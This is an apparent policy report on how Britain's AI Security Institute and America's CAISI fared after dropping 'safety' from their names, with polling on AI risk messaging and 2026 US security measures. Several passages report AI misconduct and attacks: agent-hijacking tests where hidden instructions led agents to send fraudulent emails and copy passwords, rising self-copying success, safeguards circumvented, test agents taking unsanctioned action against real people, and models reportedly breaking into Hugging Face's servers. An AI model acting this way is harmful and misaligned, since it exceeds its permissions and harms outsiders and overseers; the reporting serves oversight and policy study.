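The largest public appeal of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. *Cheat sheet*, an activists' handout, puts the total at more than 136,000 signatures.

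The 2023 statement named extinction but proposed no particular measure, while the 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence and gave several reasons for it. The 2025 preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security risks before "potential human extinction". Someone who fears mass unemployment or government surveillance could sign without having any view on extinction, which may help explain why both Bannon and Rice signed. So advocates can ask for strong measures without making extinction their only argument, although a ban on all superintelligence is hard to justify if the worry is only about jobs.

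### What the public thinks

Americans are worried about AI whichever words advocates choose. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent said too slowly.

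Respondents to the same poll also rated possible priorities for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on human control but differed more on competition with other countries. An American politician who wants to appeal to both parties would therefore do better to talk about control than about competition. But people can call any number of goals important without choosing between them, and the poll did not measure what they would give up for human control.

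Agreement with warnings of extinction also varies by audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40 percent agreed. This gap is a reason not to assume that a message popular with voters will work on congressional staff, although it does not prove that educated audiences are more sceptical, because the samples and dates differ.

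A forum post titled *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public campaigns. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years while campaigners talked more about existential risk. This doesn't show that the campaigners caused the fall, as people may just have got used to chatbots. The AP-NORC results also make it hard to believe that Americans have stopped caring about control. The post does not extend its advice to conversations with politicians, and it praises ControlAI's work with them.

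### Experiments on messages

Experiments are better evidence than polls because researchers decide at random who sees which message. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, PNAS, 2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. In three preregistered experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms to society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the complaint where public opinion is concerned, but the experiments did not test whether the two issues compete for grants or time in parliament.

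Advocates of softer language can cite the same experiments, because participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. Starting with present dangers appeals to a concern that most people already have.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies with randomly varied features so that researchers can isolate each feature's effect. Across seven countries, including the United States, Britain and China, respondents preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. They also preferred international rules to national ones, most clearly for military AI. These results suggest that "safety" still appeals to the public even though two governments removed it from the names of their institutes. But the experiment compared safety with innovation, not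 security, so it cannot show whether governments or advocates should prefer the word "safety" or "security".

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly compares messages about safety, security, China and extinction and reports the results by party. Both sides of the dispute therefore rely mostly on experience and intuition to predict how Republicans and Democrats will react.

### Persuading officials, and how to test it

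Evidence about officials is even more limited. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023 but only recorded their opinions, without trying to change them. ControlAI tried to persuade politicians in its briefings, but it had no comparison group, and those who accepted a meeting may have been more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation.

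Events may also matter more than wording. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless". Elections also influence lawmakers. Leicht said in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* that many in both parties were "still hiding" and would wait for post-midterm polls before deciding what to do.

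Researchers could settle which language persuades more lawmakers by assigning them at random to different briefings. The same advocates could brief one group on cyberattacks and weapons, a second on extinction, and a third on both. Suppose plain talk persuades half of the lawmakers who hear it and security language persuades a third. Researchers would need about 140 lawmakers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, as many as García Martínez and her colleagues introduced to the subject in a year and a half. The American state legislatures, with more than 7,000 members, are large enough. Since lawmakers persuade each other, researchers would have to assign whole legislatures or committees to the same briefing, which would require more lawmakers.

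Signatures would be a poor measure of success, because each message would win support for its own statement. Researchers should instead record what lawmakers do over the following year, including whether they vote for a measure that makes sense only if loss of control is possible, such as a power to halt a model's training. They should also ask lawmakers what they think the advocates fear most. If those who heard only about cyberattacks and weapons answer incorrectly, and trust the advocates less once they learn the right answer, critics of softened language will have evidence for their objection.

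## What the two institutes did under their new names

By the end of November 2026, the British institute had gone 21 months without "safety" in its name and the American centre nearly 18. The British institute kept a large budget, published often and started an international fund for alignment research. The American centre ran some careful tests with much less money, but in 2026 it lost two directors in four months, and White House officials stopped most of its public reports.

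| Measure | Britain, before | Britain, after | United States, before | United States, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100 million to start with; no comparable yearly figure | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| Staff | No comparable figure | More than 100 technical staff, about 200 people in all | No official figure | 34 by one newspaper's count; no official figure |
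| Leadership | Stable | Chief technology officer became vice-chair in September 2026 | One director, who left in February 2025 | Two directors gone between April and July 2026, then an acting one |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Publications | Test results from May 2024 | Frequent, including results for named American models | Joint reports with Britain on two American models | Reports on Chinese models; most public reports halted in June 2026 |
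| Loss of control | In the remit | Grants for alignment, research on control, tests of self-copying | Covered only in general terms | Little sign of it in the main published tests |
| Social harms | Bias and misinformation in the remit | Persuasion and criminal misuse, but bias no longer a focus | Fairness among the research consortium's subjects | Chinese propaganda and censorship, unreported in 2026 |

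Neither government appears to have published what its testers spent on loss of control or on bias, so the last two rows compare only activities.

### Money and people in Britain

Britain's science and technology ministry, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the institute in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the four years after that. This is a 9 percent cut even before inflation, so adopting the word "security" evidently did not win the institute further increases from the Treasury. But the institute's managers now have a planned £240 million for the four years to 2030, so they can hire people for research that takes years.

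AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that they came even though the government pays less than the companies do. The new name did not stop the institute from recruiting, but it is unknown whether it put off some researchers, particularly those who study discrimination, because nobody has counted the people who chose not to apply.

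The institute also had direct access to the prime minister through Jade Leung, who helped to set it up and was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham had not yet chosen a new adviser. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had also written about his coming departure. Britain's institute was therefore changing leaders too, but ministers announced Leung's move in advance, explained it and kept her involved.

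### British research on control and persuasion

The institute's research agenda includes three kinds of remedy for the risks on its list: safeguards against malicious users, alignment, and control in case alignment fails. Only the safeguards are "security" in the ordinary sense of keeping out an attacker.

In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment and control. It began with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon, and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined, the fund had reached £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. By comparison, the UK government put £5 million into the institute's Challenge Fund, which paid at most £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as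 misuse and protecting critical systems.

The fund is the best evidence that research on loss of control continued after the institute was renamed, and probably grew. It is weaker evidence about ministers' priorities, because much of the money came from outside the government. The institute now asks OpenAI and Anthropic for research money as well as for access to the models it tests.

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of two years of testing. One set of tests covered steps in self-copying, such as obtaining computing power and moving a model's files to another machine. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, although the testers thought that models would probably still fail outside the laboratory. The testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.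 This took experts about seven hours with one newer model, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. The institute had now published measurements for two of the three groups of risk that the word "safety" once covered.

Some research on the third group, social harms, also continued. That same month *Science* published a study by the institute's researchers and academic colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with 19 AI models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions and measured how far people's opinions moved. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and some instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to each person made much less difference. The methods that worked best also tended to make the models less accurate. Peter Kyle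 had said that the institute's staff did not look into free speech, and the study stayed within that limit because it measured what persuades people and did not propose rules about what anyone may say.

In spring 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Soon afterwards, American testers could no longer publish this kind of information about American models.

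On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cyber test. Staff found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to find out what the agents could do. The episode fits both meanings of the institute's work. It was a lapse in security because staff failed to contain a system they were testing, and a small case of loss of control because nobody had told the agents to go after outsiders.

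### Access that depends on goodwill

The British institute cannot make a company hand over a model. Developers choose to give it access before release, often with the safeguards reduced, and the testers report what they find. The developer then decides what to fix and when to release the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit this arrangement with uncovering dozens of vulnerabilities, but note that only new legislation could require companies to cooperate.

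The leading companies are American, so their goodwill depends partly on Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. If a company gives testers three weeks before a release, a 17-day delay leaves them four days.

Depending on companies for access to models also affects what testers can comfortably say. The institute's staff know that a company that dislikes a published result can be slower to share its next model. There is no evidence that staff have softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders have to trust that they have not. The change of name did not help, because Kyle asked for no new powers when he announced it.

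Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted testers, and that it study how to verify international agreements on AI. The institute already has some influence that does not depend on early access, because other countries' institutes use Inspect, its free software for running tests. The American centre used Inspect when it tested a Chinese model in 2026.

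### The American tests of Chinese models

The centre's best-known work under its new name is its evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. The centre compared three of the Chinese company's models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on nearly all of them, by the widest margin in software engineering and hacking.

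The differences in security were much larger. In one test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a job, a technique called agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and copied out passwords. When the researchers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

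Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support only a narrower conclusion, that a business should not let these particular models read untrusted emails without extra protection. The same advice applied, less urgently, to the American models. A British or Indian company would be relying on foreign AI whether it chose an American or a Chinese model.

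The choice of tests also favoured Lutnick's message. NIST reported how often models repeated Chinese political narratives but gave no equivalent figure for American narratives. In its summary, NIST said DeepSeek lagged on cost because one American model was 35 percent cheaper at similar performance. It also said DeepSeek lagged on adoption, while reporting that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January. These choices do not make the measurements wrong, but a reader who distrusts Lutnick may discount the hijacking result, which was the evaluation's most useful finding.

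The next DeepSeek evaluation was more restrained. CAISI (2026) published its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 without any comment from Lutnick. The testers had committed to a set of tests in advance so they could not pick the ones that made American models look good. They concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested two months.

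To get a single score from many tests, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, *θ*, each task has a difficulty, *δ*, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

The centre then rescales ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the time a task that V4 solves half the time.

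The testers also reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven sets of tasks. This reversed the first evaluation's impression about cost and was unlikely to please a department promoting American AI. Like the public willingness to specify tests in advance, the finding suggests that the centre's scientists could still reach their own conclusions.

British testers found a smaller gap. In their hacking tests, V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two results are compatible because the American figure also covers mathematics, science and programming.

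### Agreements with companies and a chemistry test

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, so the centre now worked with all the leading American developers. According to NIST (2026), companies often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

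Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later that month, a few weeks after the government announced these agreements, the department removed their details from its website without explanation. The agreements may well have continued.

The centre's work with Scale AI led to a chemistry test called DualChem in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it has 600 questions, such as how to make a compound, that a chemist might ask for good or bad reasons. Earlier tests mostly used obviously harmful requests. DualChem is meant to show how much a model would help a novice and whether it recognises the danger.

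Scale tested about 30 models on it. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Even when models recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, they usually answered it. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The low accuracy gives some protection, because a novice who gets wrong answers half the time is not yet close to making a weapon. That protection will disappear as models improve, unless they also get better at judging when to refuse.

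DualChem had little to do with the centre's change of name. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and government officials chose chemistry as the subject. The project continued the work on weapons, which both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but he was gone within days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in *The Hill* that the White House pushed him out on his fourth day because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. A Commerce official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that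 the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

The accounts disagree about whether he had started, and the official's version does not explain the change of mind. Hostility towards Anthropic is the more convincing explanation, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If so, the White House objected to a particular employer, and the word "safety" had little to do with it.

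His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research non-profit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though PYMNTS reported that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while still running the agency. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

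### The halt in publishing

In early June, between these two departures, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the pause would last while the administration carried out a new executive order on advanced AI. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop secret tests of hacking ability, which some officials thought duplicated the centre's existing work.

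Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But the centre's reports consisted mostly of scores and short descriptions, which are more useful to a hospital or a bank than to an attacker.

The halt was not complete. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to hack. Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, so companies needed the warning quickly. The centre gave American customers no similar new report on the stronger American models.

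Members of both parties objected. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that the centre's public findings about DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the removal of both directors, the deleted web pages and the blocked reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the White House had requested in its AI Action Plan. The May report on DeepSeek V4 contains no such findings.

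In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that Lutnick's department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covered the whole department, not just the centre.

Budd and Khanna both defended the centre mainly as a source of information about China. This argument was already established in May 2025, when the centre still had its old name and the leaders of the House China committee from both parties urged Lutnick to give it a larger role in countering Chinese AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). Rivalry with China won the centre supporters in Congress. These supporters asked about hacking and propaganda,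 and none of the three letters is mainly about whether people could lose control of an American model.

### An informal line to the White House

By November the centre had its third name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to two former government officials, the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

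The British institute also had a close link to its head of government, because Leung advised the prime minister while she was the institute's chief technology officer. A close link alone therefore doesn't show that politicians interfere. But Leung's double role was public, and Parliament could ask a minister about it. When the link is informal, there is no record of who asked for a change to a report. Publishing might have exposed such a change, but the centre's testers had already stopped doing it regularly.

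### A bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June, about two weeks after news of the halt, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a basis in law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had earlier proposed a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, sponsored the bill. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* records a congressman promising a "Great American AI Act" for this purpose at an earlier hearing.

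Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte himself called this "insufficient" for all the centre would have to do. He proposed $100 million, which would have put its funding slightly above that of its British counterpart, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. An authorisation only sets what Congress may spend, and a separate vote each year decides what the centre receives.

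The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, adding the word "security", which Lutnick had left out. Members of both parties could evidently accept "security" as easily as "standards". A law would make it much harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre. Whether it would also protect a director from the White House, or keep a report from being withheld, depends on the bill's details.

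### What happened to the work on bias

The two governments dropped promises to work on bias and fairness more than they dropped research, although critics of both renamings said they had dropped the subjects themselves. The British institute published its first test results in May 2024, long before its renaming. They covered chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to act independently and the strength of safeguards. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, again for weapons, hacking and software skills but not for discrimination.

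In Britain, work on bias stayed with the ministry's programmes on fairness and AI assurance, as Kyle told Parliament. The institute dropped its plan to examine frontier models for discrimination, and no other public body took it over. Research on persuasion continued, and work on AI-made images of child sexual abuse gained a dedicated team. Research on a social harm was therefore more likely to continue if ministers could connect that harm with crime or elections.

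The American institute had never done much work on discrimination either. NIST published its main guide to bias in AI in 2022, a year before the institute existed, and Oduro recalled that the institute's planned working group on society became one on safety and security almost at once. The encouragement for the research consortium's 280 members to study fairness definitely ended in 2025. More work may have been lost among those members than inside the centre, because universities and companies had far more people who could do it, but no one has counted how many projects stopped.

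The administration replaced this work with tests for a different kind of bias, whether Chinese models repeat party propaganda. By 2026 the centre had stopped publishing those results too.

### Why the two bodies fared differently

Both governments dropped the word "safety", so that change alone cannot explain why the two bodies fared differently. A centre named for "standards" may have looked less suited to secret work than one named for "security", but the order of events gives this explanation only limited support. The American centre tested DeepSeek and signed new agreements under its new name, and its worst troubles began ten months after the renaming, following the alarm over Mythos and the quarrel with Anthropic. The National Security Agency would have had a strong claim to classified hacking tests whatever the centre was called.

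Much of the difference in size comes from a funding gap that existed before either institute was renamed. Britain had already committed £100 million when Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million. A body with 200 people can also lose a senior scientist without having to stop work on a whole subject. But American funding did not fall in 2026, so a lack of money cannot explain why the centre stopped publishing that June.

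Political support is the explanation that best fits the timing. The British institute kept its role under a Conservative and then a Labour government, and its chief technology officer advised the prime minister. In Washington, Lutnick had praised the centre's work, but White House officials overruled his department on the centre's director and reports. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had left in March without a successor. When the White House set up Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved.

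Neither institute had a law to protect it or to give it access to models. The lack of a law did more damage in Washington, where the people in charge had turned against parts of the centre's work, than in Britain, where no prime minister has yet been hostile to the institute.

Two bodies are too few to measure how much each cause contributed, especially since political support brings funding, which pays for staff. South Korea's institute is a useful third case because it has "safety" in its name and is backed by a law, yet it is still small and cannot count on access to models.

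## 2026: security powers, super intelligence and the return of loss of control

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recalled in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. Officials had talked for years about AI hacking as something that might happen, and now a company was giving up sales because of it.

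British ministers reacted within days. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, that the most serious attacks had always depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new models could do work that used to need rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, wrote separately in the Financial Times to urge organisations to improve their defences.

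The scarcity of skilled hackers had protected a lot of people. A dentist's surgery with old software was fairly safe because anyone good enough to break in had richer targets. If a model can do the same work for a few pounds, the surgery becomes worth attacking. Epoch AI, a research group, asked in June whether people had exaggerated the model's abilities. It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

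Mythos suited the language of security almost perfectly, because the danger was a criminal or hostile state using a powerful tool. It also showed how much depended on one company's restraint. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had spent 2025 trying to save the US centre, could now ask for much more. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), dated 11 May, praised President Trump's reported plan to screen frontier models before their release. It cited Mythos as the reason to replace voluntary, developer-led oversight with "structured pre-deployment assurance".

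### Early access and a forced withdrawal

In June Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Its text expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, concluded from these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the United States now had a licensing system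 in practice.

A voluntary rule can work like a licence. Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 March. It can release the model at once and risk an order to withdraw it after customers have built products on it, or it can hand the model to the government and wait until the end of the month. The June order does not forbid immediate release, but after what happened to Anthropic, most companies would probably wait.

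Export controls require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods or technology to foreigners, and in AI the United States had used them mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Congress did not design them for judging whether a model is safe enough for Americans. But a company that sells a model over the internet has customers in many countries and foreign staff in its offices, so a rule about foreigners can disrupt its whole business.

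The action went further than anything Joe Biden had done. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their largest models but not to ask permission, and the Republican platform still called it dangerous. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later his department used a national security power to take two models off the market. Renaming an institute had fallen well short of the exceptional measures described in securitisation theory, but this action came much closer and needed no new law.

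Outsiders could not see the standard officials applied. In August, *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that the White House had announced its framework for evaluating frontier models but would not publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details. Some of the tests may have to stay secret, because a published hacking test can help hackers. Publishing the criteria for passing, however, would let developers build safeguards to meet them and let competitors check that officials treat everyone alike. A memo of 9 October, listed on FAS's *Emerging Technology* page, asked for independent assessment of frontier AI and for published criteria on who counts as a trusted partner.

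### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a risk

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October,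 according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings favour opposite sides but do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different laws. The Californian court found that the government had punished a company for its opinions, while the appeals majority accepted that the same company might be a danger as a supplier. Both findings could in principle be true, since a government can have a bad motive and a real worry at once.

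The Pentagon's worry is understandable, since a supplier that can change how a model behaves might do so in the middle of an operation it dislikes. But AI safety researchers want developers to have this ability so that somebody can correct a model that turns out to be dangerous. The Pentagon feared losing control of a tool to the company that made it, while safety researchers fear that everyone, including the company, will lose control of it. A rule that reduces one risk can increase the other. If Anthropic gave up all influence over the models it supplied, the Pentagon would have a more dependable contractor, but Anthropic could not repair a fault that the Pentagon had missed.

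In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. That is close to part of what Anthropic had wanted when it refused to supply fully autonomous weapons. Trump gave this assurance to China, a rival power, after the Pentagon had declined to give it to Anthropic.

### What security powers did for safety

Since 2023, people who wanted to prevent AI disasters had asked for testing before release and for somebody with the power to stop a dangerous model. No American government had given them either, and Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have provided a version of both in California. But by the summer of 2026 the federal government was looking at models before release and had shown that it could remove them from sale. ARI's letter argues for mandatory checks almost entirely on national security grounds. A Republican White House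 seems unlikely to have gone as far for the sake of "AI safety".

The same powers also worked against safety, in at least three ways.

Officials used the harshest measures on Anthropic, the company that had been most open about its own model's dangers. There is no proof that they meant to punish candour, but another developer could conclude from this that it is risky to announce an alarming ability or to set public limits on military use.

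Washington's reviews also interfered with an ally's. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* on 25 September that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, the second time in a month for Anthropic. During the 17 days before access resumed, fewer independent testers were examining the most capable models.

The executive order told agencies to develop secret tests of hacking ability. People outside the American government don't know whether it also checks new models for deception or resistance to shutdown. A reviewer who checks only whether criminals could misuse a model may approve one that its developers poorly understand.

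The language of security gave governments real powers, but advocates had little say over their use. Ole Wæver had warned environmental campaigners of this in 1995, pointing out that state elites decide what counts as security. For AI, the change in language may still have been worthwhile, because a government with the power to stop a release over hacking could later stop one over loss of control. But that would require officials who take the danger of losing control seriously, and in September 2026 the president was calling it a hoax.

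### Artificial intelligence becomes "super intelligence"

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Eight days later, he told the United Nations General Assembly that AI needed a better name because "artificial" made it sound fake. On 29 September, he signed an order subtitled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the rest applies only as far as the law allows. The White House explained in a fact sheet that the old name implies machines merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy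 coined that name in 1955 in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The only consultation the order cites is a poll on Trump's social network, Truth Social, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

The order gives super intelligence the same legal meaning that American law already gives artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one.

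A spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence in federal documents. Safety researchers had used nearly the same word for machines far beyond human ability, which do not yet exist and which many of them want governments to prohibit. Under the federal definition, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would be a call to ban existing software, including spam filters. If the official usage spreads, people who warn about machines beyond human control will first have to explain that they mean something else.

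Trump's stated reasons were about prestige, and none suggests that he wanted to disarm the critics. He had already renamed a gulf and a lake. The new term may not reassure anyone either. "Artificial intelligence" had become a dull phrase, while "super intelligence" prompts people to ask what happens if the machines are cleverer than their owners, so a department that warns of the risks of super intelligence will sound more alarmed than it intends.

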